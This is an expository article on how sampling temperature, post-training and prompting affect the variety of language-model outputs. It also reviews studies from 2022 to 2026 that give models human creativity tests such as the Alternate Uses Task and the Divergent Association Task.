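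A language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and most of them make no sense in any given place. Suppose one token fits and scores 15, while 50,000 unsuitable tokens score 0. At temperature 1 the model picks the suitable token 98.5% of the time. At temperature 2 it picks it only 3.5% of the time, because there are so many unsuitable tokens. Each mistake also becomes part of the text the model uses to score the next token. For much the same reason, Rochester expected chaos from a computer that occasionally executed a random instruction.

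Engineers therefore usually discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Nucleus sampling, which Ari Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities reach a chosen total, often 0.9. In the three-word example at temperature 1, the first two words add up to 0.91, so the third is discarded and the other two are rescaled to 0.73 and 0.27. At temperature 2 the first two add up to only 0.81, so all three stay. The method keeps more tokens when the model spreads probability more evenly among them. A simpler method, top-*k* sampling, keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as the 50 most probable.

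### Testing higher temperatures

In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested many researchers' claim that temperature controls a model's creativity. They gave Llama 2-Chat, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2, limiting its choice of each token to the 50 most probable. They compared the results with the story the model writes when it always picks the most probable token.

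Thirty-six people each rated five of 31 stories on scales from 1 to 5. Raising the temperature by 1 raised the novelty rating by about 0.3 points and made the stories about 0.24 points harder to follow. Over the whole temperature range, the gain in novelty was only about 0.6 points. Temperature had no significant effect on how typical the texts were as stories or on how well their sentences fitted together.

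The researchers also generated 100 stories at each temperature and converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The stories from high and low temperatures largely overlapped. Raising the temperature made unusual stories quicker to find but did not make new kinds of stories possible. The study was small, with one prompt, one model and no expert readers, and the raters agreed only moderately.

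Other work suggests that the result was not limited to that model. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions kept producing similar text in story completion and free writing, even at high temperatures. They attributed part of this similarity to the fixed markers that separate the user's messages from the model's in a chat.

### Randomness before the first word

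Temperature adds chance separately at each word, but many creative products depend on a decision the writer has to make before starting. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, give the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the answer before writing the question, because the answer is the only reason to put shoes and spies together.

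Nagarajan and colleagues built four toy tasks with this property. Two imitate Boden's combinational creativity by requiring the model to find new connections in a network it has memorized. The other two imitate exploratory creativity by requiring the model to produce new patterns that obey a rule.

- In Sibling Discovery, the network consists of parents and their children. The model has to name two children of the same parent and then the parent.
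- In Triangle Discovery, it has to name three points that are all connected to one another.
- In Circle Construction, it has to write a jumbled list of links that form a single closed ring when someone puts them in order.
- Line Construction is the same except that the links form a line with two ends.

The score is the share of all outputs that obey the rule, do not appear in the training examples and do not repeat earlier outputs. If a model produces 100 outputs, of which 20 break the rule, another 30 copy training examples and another 10 repeat earlier outputs, its score is 40/100 = 0.4. This measure is close to the standard definition of creativity, and because a computer can check every condition, the tasks need no human judges.

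The Sibling Discovery task shows why learning to predict one token at a time works badly. The natural method is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children. During ordinary training, however, the model sees both children before it has to predict the parent, so it learns the shortcut of naming the parent they share and has little reason to learn to choose the parent in advance. It then has to learn the second child from the first, which means learning pairs of siblings. With 10 parents of 100 children each, there are 1,000 links between parents and children but about 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings. A model with enough examples could still learn all the pairs, but this is inefficient.

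Nagarajan and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods that make a model predict the whole sequence at once. On the two discovery tasks, these methods raised the score of a model with 2 billion parameters nearly fivefold, mainly because the model copied fewer training examples. Much smaller models of the same type gained little or nothing. Diffusion models, which start with every token hidden and gradually fill them in, scored up to five times as high as ordinary models of similar size.

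The team also tried moving the randomness to the start. They put a meaningless random string in front of every training example, then gave the trained model new random strings, which served the same purpose as McCulloch's random tape. The model produced varied and correct outputs even when it always picked the most probable next token. In the larger model, temperature sampling without a random string scored close to zero because the outputs kept repeating.

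Nagarajan and colleagues do not know why the random strings work. They suggest that a string fixed at the start lets a model commit to one plan and then carry it out, whereas a model using temperature sampling has to keep many plans open at every word. The evidence is limited. The method needs special training and brought no gain for diffusion models, and on two of the tasks the small model's advantage over temperature sampling depended on top-*k* sampling. In news summarization, a more realistic task, predicting many tokens at once gave larger models only slightly more variety, and not on every dataset. None of the toy tasks involves transformational creativity.

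### Base models and post-trained models

Temperature also has a small effect because of how companies train their models. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in stages. The model first learns to imitate example answers, then learns from comparisons to favor answers that raters prefer. The last stage is often reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

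In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of it. When they asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model's answers were fairly evenly spread. The post-trained versions favored 7, as people also tend to, and one of them gave it most of the time. Raising the temperature to as high as 3 on the smaller versions still left the answers less even than the base model's, because much of the extra probability went to invalid answers.

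The models were also asked for ten numbers in a row. Truly random sequences most often have three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none. The base model also produced three repeats most often, while all but one of the larger post-trained versions clearly favored sequences with no repeats, as did the smaller ones. Post-training had taught the models to produce sequences that look random to people.

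West and Potts then had the models play rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that calculated the model's most likely next move and countered it. The larger base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, and one post-trained version won 17% and lost 67%.

Their poetry test is more relevant to creativity. Separate groups of people compared four-line poems on four everyday topics for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic and never the most pleasant. Preference had a modest correlation with pleasantness (0.34) and almost none with originality (−0.08). Each model had only five poems per topic, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result suggests that training a model on what people prefer can unintentionally make it less original.

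### Counting different answers

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured output diversity on 1,100 prompts that invite many answers, such as "Tell me a riddle". They took 1,000 of these from real conversations with ChatGPT and wrote the rest. Each of 20 leading models answered each prompt ten times at temperature 1. A trained classifier then grouped two answers together if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other. It agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 test pairs.

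The results ranged widely, with small models at the top:

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion values | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion values | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion values | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion values | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The usefulness score combines variety with quality. It assumes that after each answer a user has an 80% chance of asking for another, so later answers count for less, and a repeat counts for nothing. A model that gives ten different answers, each rated 8 out of 10 for quality, scores 8, while one that gives the same answer of that quality ten times scores about 1.8. The smallest Llama model had the most variety but a mediocre usefulness score, because many of its answers were poor.

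Zhang and colleagues also answered 100 of the prompts themselves, and the eight of them together gave more varied answers than most of the models. They acknowledge a problem with comparing one model to eight people. One person asked eight times which car to buy would probably name the same car every time, so a model can give less varied answers than the group and still be more varied than one person. Variety still matters because millions of people consult the same few models, and each may get the same suggestion.

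### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

Jiang, Chai and colleagues argued in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that users gain little variety by switching between models. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations, chose 100 of them, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They measured the similarity of two answers by comparing their embeddings, with 1 for identical meaning and values near 0 for unrelated texts. In their main analysis, the average similarity between a model's own answers to a request was above 0.8 for 79% of model-request pairs.

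Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote identical mottos for a social media page. In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and on a two-dimensional map the answers seemed to fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Jiang and colleagues also tried min-*p* sampling, which discards tokens that are much less probable than the top one. Even at temperature 2 with this filter, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

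Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined these results and found the claim overstated. Jiang and colleagues had used pairs of answers to different requests as their baseline, and such pairs have a similarity of only about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also had a similarity above 0.8, because the answers share a topic, vocabulary and format. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

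The reanalysis makes the metaphor example look different but hardly more creative. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the original answers, which came from 43 models. Of these answers, 90% compared time to a river and only about 3% to weaving, one of many rare ideas. Rivers are among the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may have reflected what people write. A comparison with human answers would settle this, but neither team has one. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

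Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, asked whether different models' answers are becoming more alike. They gave 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 the same 100 open-ended requests and Guilford's unusual-uses test with ten everyday objects. They compared answers only between models released in the same period by different companies, and measured distance as one minus similarity. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that no single company's models caused the trend, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different selections of models, and the distance fell every time.

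Patel and colleagues infer that models are becoming less creative on such tasks, but they measured only how alike the answers are. Two models can both give good, unusual answers that happen to match. The researchers also treated each model's list of uses as a single text and did not control for length, so a shared layout or similar length could account for part of the trend. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study does not show whether individual models became more repetitive. The decline on the unusual-uses test is large enough to take seriously, but the decline on ordinary requests is so small that a change in style might explain it.

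### Why post-training narrows the output

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss of variety stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. All the versions start from the same base model. The Think version was trained on worked reasoning from two other models, and the Instruct version continued from Think's first stage with examples from many sources. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages. The table shows how much variety of meaning each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks.

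| Version | Imitating examples | Learning from preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The training stage that most reduces variety differs between models. A model that imitates only two teacher models loses most of its variety immediately, while one trained on broader examples loses more of it later. Leaving out the Think models' visible reasoning did not restore the variety, so the loss comes from what the models learned, not from the format of their answers.

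Some of the lost variety had no value because it came from wrong answers, which can differ from one another in many ways. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. In their comparison of stories, sixteen from the base model contained about 6.9 effectively different ones, and sixteen from either Think or Instruct contained about 2.6. Yet a language model used as a judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

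The people who rate answers may also contribute to the narrowing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a different group from the makers of NoveltyBench, found that raters systematically favor familiar text. A simplified calculation shows how such a bias can grow. Preference training typically aims to give each answer a new probability proportional to

p × exp(r/b)

where *p* is the answer's probability before this training, *r* is its rating, and *b* sets how close the model must stay to its earlier behavior. Suppose all the answers are equally good but raters add a bonus for familiarity, so that *r* = *a* × log *p*. The new probability is then proportional to *p* raised to the power 1 + *a*/*b*. If *a* is twice *b*, the power is 3, and three equally good answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end up with 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

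This has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of one third. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature cannot fully undo it, because that setting acts on single tokens and makes nonsense more likely along with the good answers that had become rare. That would explain what West and Potts saw when they raised the temperature.

Reward models, the programs that often stand in for human raters during training, can add to the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared reward models' scores with 25 human ratings for each of many answers and found weaker agreement among answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model scores one of several equally good answers higher, training teaches the language model to overproduce that answer.

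### Remedies

The simplest way to seek more variety is to reword the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a prompt asking for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the measured variety, and the poet version more than tripled one measure of it. But the number of distinct ideas hardly changed, at about 3.3 with the plain prompt and 4.0 with the poet prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified did fall, however, from 48% to about 35%.

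Showing a model its earlier answers increases variety more than paraphrasing the prompt or telling the model to be original, which help only a little. On 100 NoveltyBench prompts, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked three leading models for a different answer while keeping the previous answers visible to them. All three models roughly matched the variety of answers from eight human writers.

Verbalized sampling makes a similar request in one step. The user asks for, say, five responses, each with its probability, and tells the model to sample them from the full range of possible answers. According to The Decoder's *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique*, this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a direct request did. The gain may not come from the stated probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many possible answers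 to compare the method with a plain request for all the answers at once. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, the plain request scored 92.8% for coverage and the original verbalized prompt 77.6%. With a smaller Llama model, the scores were 92.4% and 89.3%.

Other methods change the training. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model so that the variety of its outputs can be controlled during sampling, which kept its attempts at mathematics and programming problems varied during reinforcement learning. Variety matters there because a model learns from the attempts that succeed. If each different approach to a problem has a 5% chance of working, sixteen different approaches have a 56% chance of producing at least one success, while sixteen attempts that repeat only two approaches have about a 10% chance. Programs that search for discoveries by generating and testing many candidates depend on variety in the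 same way.

### What the evidence does to Rochester's claim

Rochester thought a machine would probably need randomness to overcome the programmer's prejudices. In a language model, the prejudices of the people who trained it are built into the scores that determine how likely each random draw is. A model that learned to prefer rivers will usually draw a river, and raising the temperature enough to prevent this also makes it draw nonsense. Randomness can overcome a prejudice only if it comes from a source the prejudice does not affect, such as the random strings used by Nagarajan and colleagues.

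Rochester's guess about the source of guidance holds up better. A language model at a moderate temperature is the kind of system he had in mind, one whose small errors almost make sense. Its deviations are usually sensible because it has learned which words are plausible. But Rochester thought long-unsolved problems might need bizarre deviations, and raising the temperature does not reliably supply them, since it makes deviations larger without making them better.

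The conjecture about randomness does less to explain why asking a model for a different answer works, because the improvement comes from a record of what the model has already tried, not from added chance. This result favors the alternative Rochester had considered, trying the possibilities in order, at least for a single model that can see its own list. The model must still judge which of its answers is good, and the training that improved its judgment also narrowed its answers.

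## Human creativity tests given to language models, 2022 to 2026

Measures of variety show how much a model's answers differ from one another, but not how they compare with people's. Psychologists already had creativity tests with scores from thousands of people, and in 2022 they began giving these tests to language models. Within two years the models were scoring above the average person on several of them. Researchers then checked what the scores predict about a model's other creative work, and the results cast doubt on whether the tests were the measure that the field had lacked since 1955.

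### The tests and their scoring

The Alternate Uses Task is the common modern name for Guilford's test of unusual uses. People usually get two or three minutes to list uses for each object. In studies of language models, either human judges rate the answers, often from 1 to 5, or a program calculates their semantic distance, which is one minus the similarity between the embeddings of the object and the answer. If "fork" and "comb" had a similarity of 0.3, the answer "comb" would score 0.7. The program gives the same score to a clever answer and a senseless one if they are equally far from the object.

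The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which the American psychologist E. Paul Torrance developed in the 1960s, combine several tasks of this kind. In one task, Consequences, people list what would happen if, for example, humans no longer needed sleep. Scorers rate the answers much as they do on Guilford's test.

The Remote Associates Test is based on Mednick's theory that creative people connect weakly related ideas. Its convergent-thinking puzzles ask for one word that links three others, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and the score is the share of correct answers.

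Jay Olson and colleagues published the Divergent Association Task in 2021. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program scores the list:

score = 100 × the average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of words

If someone names only three words, and the pairs have similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the distances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their average is 0.8, so the score is 80. Ten words make 45 pairs, and people score about 77 or 78 on average. The score measures only novelty, as distance between words, because a list of unrelated nouns has no purpose it could serve well or badly.

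### Models against people, 2022 to 2024

The comparisons from these years tested models that are now several generations old, but they still show how much the results depend on how researchers designed the tests.

*Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (Stevenson, Smal and colleagues, 2022) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with 42 students in Amsterdam. The students had two minutes per object to think of uses for a book, a fork and a tin can, and the researchers ran GPT-3 on the same objects 144 times. Two judges rated more than 1,600 answers without knowing which came from the model. They rated the students' answers slightly more original and surprising, and GPT-3's clearly more useful. One student suggested using a tin can as a reminder of Andy Warhol, while GPT-3 proposed a herb garden and a wind chime.

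For both the students and GPT-3, more original answers tended to be less useful, with correlations of −0.56 and −0.61 respectively. Stevenson and colleagues considered the students more creative because researchers usually give originality more weight. A judge who cared mainly about usefulness would have chosen GPT-3. The conditions also differed, since the researchers tuned GPT-3's instructions and settings beforehand, while the students' Dutch answers lost some subtleties in translation.

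GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, did much better. Guzik, Byrge and Gilde gave it the Torrance tests that year, and its answers ranked in the top 1% for originality. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) cite this result among several in which language models scored at or above human level.

Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, tested 256 people, two versions of ChatGPT and the writing tool Copy.ai. The task was to find uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The people had 30 seconds for each object, and each chatbot did the test in 11 separate sessions. A program measured the semantic distance between each object and its suggested uses, and six raters scored the answers without knowing that some came from machines.

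The raters gave the chatbots' answers an average score of 2.9 out of 5 and the people's answers 2.5. In 7% of trials, even a person's best answer scored below 2, while a chatbot's best answer never did. GPT-4 suggested one of the better ideas for the box, "cat amusement park". The raters preferred it to "cat playhouse", which one person and the older ChatGPT had both suggested.

The paper's title refers to the single best answers. People achieved six of the eight top scores, one for each of four objects under two ways of scoring. But there were 256 people and only 33 chatbot sessions, so if the two groups had been equally good, a person would have come first about 256/289 = 89% of the time, or seven times out of eight. The top scores are therefore no evidence that the best people are better than chatbots. On each participant's best answer per object, the chatbots averaged 3.6 and people 3.2.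 The chatbots remained ahead after *Author Correction* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2024) fixed an error in the analysis.

Thirty seconds per object is very little time for a person, though plenty for a chatbot. Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025) repeated the experiment with 100 people in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*. Half worked under the old conditions, while the others had two minutes per object and were asked for many ideas as well as good ones. The second group's best answers kept up with the chatbots'. Because the time and the instructions changed together, the experiment does not show which helped more.

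Hubert and colleagues gave the Alternate Uses Task, Consequences and the Divergent Association Task to 151 people and, in 151 separate sessions, to GPT-4. On the first two tasks, they told GPT-4 to give as many answers as the person it was matched with, so that it could not gain an advantage by giving more. A program scored originality by semantic distance, and GPT-4 scored higher than the people on all three tasks. On the Divergent Association Task, GPT-4 averaged 84.6 and the people averaged 77.0.

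Length may explain part of GPT-4's lead. Its answers averaged 15 words on the Alternate Uses Task and 39 on Consequences, while people's averaged 3 and 5. Length cannot explain the lead on the Divergent Association Task, where every answer is a single word. Koivisto and Grassini had noticed that adding "DIY" to an answer raised its semantic distance, so they deleted the term and limited the chatbots to three words per answer. Hubert and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had judged whether GPT-4's ideas were useful or appropriate.

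GPT-4 often repeated the same words across its lists of unrelated nouns, an early sign of a problem that later became serious. Its 151 lists included "elephant" 98 times and "quasar" 44 times, while the people's most common word, "dog", appeared only 28 times.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Haase, Hanel and Pokutta tested 14 models in February and March 2025 to see whether they were still improving (*Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, 2025). On the Divergent Association Task, each model produced 100 word lists with a prompt that named the test and 100 with a prompt that did not. The researchers ranked the scores against those of 8,907 people.

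When the prompt named the test, the average list beat 60% of people. A small DeepSeek model did worst, beating 23%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did best, beating 82%. GPT-4o beat only 43%, whereas a study had put GPT-4 ahead of 83% in 2023. But GPT-4o and GPT-4 are different models, so the drop does not show that any one model became less creative. Haase and colleagues found no sign of progress over the previous 18 to 24 months.

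Haase and colleagues also ran the Alternate Uses Task with 16 everyday objects. They used an automatic scorer to estimate originality and compared the results with those of Hubert's 151 people. All 14 models did better than the average person, but only 3 of their 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the top tenth of human scores. About 106 would have done so if the models' scores had been distributed like people's. The researchers concluded that highly creative answers from models are rare.

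The figure may exaggerate how rare they are. The researchers asked each model for 100 uses at a time, which should have produced thousands of uses, so each of the 1,061 responses may be the average for a whole list. In that case, a model that gave five brilliant uses and 95 ordinary ones would score as ordinary, while a person who gave seven answers has fewer weak ones to bring down the average.

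In a much larger study, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared several models with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task. GPT-4 scored above the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than any of the models.

Newer models have overtaken that result. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) gave the test to 55 models from ten companies, 120 times each. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 78.9, GPT-4 Turbo 87.9, GPT-5 89.7 and GPT-5.4 91.7. They used a human average of 78.4, with a standard deviation of 6.4. If human scores follow a bell curve, the more creative half of people averages about 83.5, and GPT-5.4's average is higher than about 98% of people's scores.

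The test setup also affects the scores. GPT-4o averaged 84.5 in this study and 77.3 in Haase's. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and the average person in either study. Schapiro and colleagues used different instructions and temperatures of up to 2, while Haase and colleagues kept the default settings. Model size does not explain the scores, since Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 88.5, more than GPT-4o.

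### A program that beats everyone

Schapiro and colleagues then showed that a few lines of code can get a higher score than people or language models. Their program works in three steps:

1. It picks a noun at random from a list of about 42,000.
2. It finds the noun whose embedding is, on average, least similar to those of the words already chosen, and adds it.
3. It repeats the second step until it has ten nouns.

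Such a program is called greedy because it makes the best available choice at each step without planning ahead. Over 120 runs it averaged 94.1, against 81.1 for the language models and 78.4 for people. The program's and models' scores are averaged over three sets of embeddings, but the human score uses only one. The small gap between models and people is therefore inexact, though the program's lead is much too large for this to matter.

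The greedy program's score of 94.1 would put it in the top 1% of people by the bell-curve estimate, the same rank Guzik and colleagues reported for ChatGPT's originality on the Torrance tests. The program contains only a list of nouns, their embeddings and the scoring rule. Like Ventura's imaginary RASTER, it meets the standard without doing anything people would call creative. A high score on the Divergent Association Task is therefore not enough to show creativity, although a low score may still show that something is missing.

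The score also doesn't measure how much a model's lists differ from one another, because the test only measures distances between words within a list. A model that gave the same ten words 40 times would get the same average as one that gave 40 completely different lists that scored equally well. GPT-5.4, the top model, included "quasar" in 39 of 40 lists, and each list scored well. One of them read: quasar, moss, anvil, melody, verdict, bacterium, glacier, silk, hunger, algorithm.

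The table shows results at temperature 1. Forty lists of ten words contain 400 words.

| Model | Rank among 55 models | Most repeated word | Different words out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | "quasar", in 39 of 40 lists | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | "justice", in 40 of 40 lists | 131 |
| Command R+ | 14 | "galaxy", in 7 of 40 lists | 351 |

Raising the temperature to 2 hardly changed this. GPT-5.4 then used "quasar" in all 40 lists, and 99 different words in total.

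Post-training narrows a model's output on this test, as it does in general. Schapiro and colleagues compared five base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the average number of different words from 296 to 97. The post-trained version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters used 13 different words in 40 lists and scored 84.0, while the base version used 341 and scored 82.0. Judged by score alone, post-training made these models more creative.

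### What the scores predict

Psychologists check a test's validity by comparing its scores with other evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. Schapiro and colleagues did this for language models by calculating how closely the models' scores on each test correlated with their results on seven benchmarks, which covered creative writing, scientific ideas, output diversity and the combining of ideas. They called this correlation the test's validity. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.

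A plain correlation can mislead, because better models tend to do better at everything. The researchers therefore also calculated what they called specificity, which is the correlation that remains after removing the part of the benchmark score that general ability predicts. As their measure of general ability, they used MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam for language models. The formula is:

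specificity = (v − a × R) / √(1 − R²)

Here *v* is the test's correlation with the benchmark, *a* is the test's correlation with general ability, and *R* is the benchmark's correlation with general ability. Suppose a writing benchmark has *R* = 0.87. Test A correlates at 0.60 with the benchmark and 0.65 with general ability, which gives a specificity of (0.60 − 0.57)/0.49, or about 0.07. Test B correlates at 0.50 with the benchmark and 0.35 with general ability, which gives about 0.40. Test A adds almost nothing to what general ability already predicts, despite its higher correlation with the benchmark.

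The table gives the results for the two tests that differ most. Each cell gives validity first, then specificity.

| Benchmark | Divergent Association Task | Remote Associates Test |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing (Arena) | 0.49 / 0.39 | 0.62 / 0.15 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | 0.76 / 0.53 | 0.44 / 0.08 |
| Creative writing (Mazur) | 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.51 / 0.28 |
| Output diversity (Artificial Hivemind) | 0.30 / −0.01 | −0.24 / −0.12 |
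| Output diversity (NoveltyBench) | 0.06 / 0.08 | −0.02 / −0.01 |
| Combining ideas (Kombine) | 0.69 / 0.32 | 0.58 / 0.14 |
| Scientific ideas (LiveIdeaBench) | 0.23 / 0.20 | 0.23 / 0.07 |

The Divergent Association Task was the best predictor of creative writing, and it kept most of its predictive power after Schapiro and colleagues controlled for general ability. The Remote Associates Test lost most of its predictive power under the same control, and they concluded that for language models it is mainly a proxy for general ability. It also no longer distinguishes between the best models, since GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 all scored 93.3%.

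The researchers found that no test significantly predicted output diversity, including two newer word tests they tried. They suggest that producing one good unusual answer and producing different answers on different occasions may be separate abilities in current models, a pattern they call "jagged creativity". The word counts for GPT-5.4 are consistent with this. The correlations alone are weaker evidence because only 25 to 27 models had diversity scores. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, so a modest link could have gone unnoticed.

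The success with creative writing depends partly on the choice of controls. An earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, controlled for the exam and for the models' overall rank on Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. With both controls, the specificity of the Divergent Association Task fell to 0.05 for Arena's writing scores but remained significant for the other two writing benchmarks, at 0.41 and 0.49.

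The fall on Arena was almost unavoidable, because Arena's writing scores follow general ability so closely that they leave very little for a creativity test to explain. A test that matched a benchmark perfectly would have *v* = 1 and *a* = *R*, so its specificity would be (1 − R²)/√(1 − R²) = √(1 − R²). For Arena, *R* is 0.98 with both controls, which limits a perfect test's specificity to about 0.20. With the exam as the only control, *R* is 0.87 and the limit is 0.49.

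It is also doubtful how well the benchmarks themselves measure creativity. Arena's writing scores record which text people prefer, and West and Potts found that people's preferences among short poems had almost nothing to do with originality. A test that predicts such votes may only predict what readers like. The correlations show that scores on the word test and ratings of writing by people and judges have something in common, but not that the common factor is creativity.

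### The link to achievement in people, and leaked answers

The tests are imperfect predictors for people too. Haase and colleagues cite a 2015 review that found an average correlation of 0.27 between divergent thinking and other measures related to creativity. That was higher than for any other individual trait in the review, but divergent thinking still accounts for only about 7% (0.27²) of the variation between people on those measures. Hubert and colleagues likewise describe the tests as measures of creative potential, which does not guarantee creative achievement.

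Psychologists can reasonably assume that a person who does well on one of these tests also has certain other abilities. For example, someone who quickly thinks of ten unrelated nouns can presumably think of ten others the next day. GPT-5.4 lacks that second ability, or at least does not use it. A test that assumes the two abilities go together can therefore be misleading when given to a model, even if it is valid for people.

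The models' training data may also have included test answers. Stevenson and colleagues gave GPT-3 the Remote Associates Test and some insight puzzles, and got answers that seemed to come word for word from journal articles and manuals. This is a serious problem for a test with an answer key, because a model trained on the key can get full marks without connecting any ideas.

A model taking the Alternate Uses Task may repeat creative uses that people have published. Haase and colleagues suspected that the task is overrepresented in training data, partly because the 14 models they tested all did similarly well on it but varied widely on the Divergent Association Task. Koivisto and Grassini raised the same worry about chatbots, and added that a person may also recall an idea instead of inventing it. They recommended new tests for which no earlier answers exist.

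The Divergent Association Task has no single answer key, but repeating one good list would earn a high score every time. Haase and colleagues found that naming the test in the prompt raised the models' average ranking from the 53rd percentile to the 60th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from the 49th to the 78th. The models may have recognized the test from their training data, or they may have understood the task better. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

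Using a model to write new test questions avoids the problem of published answers. In the test set described in *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 wrote extra questions and then scored other models' answers. A high score on such a test shows that GPT-4 rated the answers highly, but not whether people would.

### The case for using the tests

The best reason to keep these tests is that one of them, the Divergent Association Task, predicts how well models do on creative writing benchmarks. Its scores correlated with the benchmarks at 0.49 to 0.76, and some of that correlation remained after the researchers controlled for general ability. In people, divergent thinking tests correlate at about 0.27 with other measures of creativity. The figures are not directly comparable, because a writing benchmark does not measure the same thing as a creative career,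 but the task may well be a better predictor for models than such tests are for people.

The tests are also cheap and easy to repeat. Schapiro and colleagues spent about $150 to run four of them on 55 models, and a laptop calculated the scores. The model rankings were stable across temperatures, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. By contrast, Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 test could need thousands of human checks for a single program. A ten-word test is a sensible first check for a developer who wants to know quickly whether a new version of a model has lost some of its range.

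Human creativity tests also allow direct comparison with people, which most benchmarks do not. A person and a model can receive the same instructions, and a psychologist can compare the model's score with those of thousands of people. The comparison only makes sense if researchers control time limits, the length of answers and the number of attempts, which they learned by getting some of these wrong in the early studies.

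Some of the defects are easy to fix. Schapiro and colleagues ran the same test 40 times and counted the different words, which gives a rough measure of variety in addition to the score for a single answer. GPT-5.4 does not look like the most creative model on both measures, because Command R+ uses more than three times as many different words.

Adding a test of quality is harder, but Schapiro and colleagues proposed one in the May version of their paper. In their Divergent Remote Association Test, the model is given several largely unrelated words, such as "heartbeat", "oscillator", "pipeline" and "topology". It must name ten nouns that differ as much as possible and could each apply to all the given words as a metaphor. The scoring program keeps only the nouns that are closer to at least one of the given words than 90% of random nouns are, then scores them by their distance from one another.

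In the researchers' example, a list including "river", "symphony", "skeleton" and "clockwork" scored 82. A list including "rhythm", "pulse" and "flow" scored 71 because its words were too similar. A list including "sunrise", "meteor" and "quasar" scored 0 because none of its words was relevant enough. The test predicted how well models did on a benchmark of scientific ideas, while none of the older tests did so in that version of the study.

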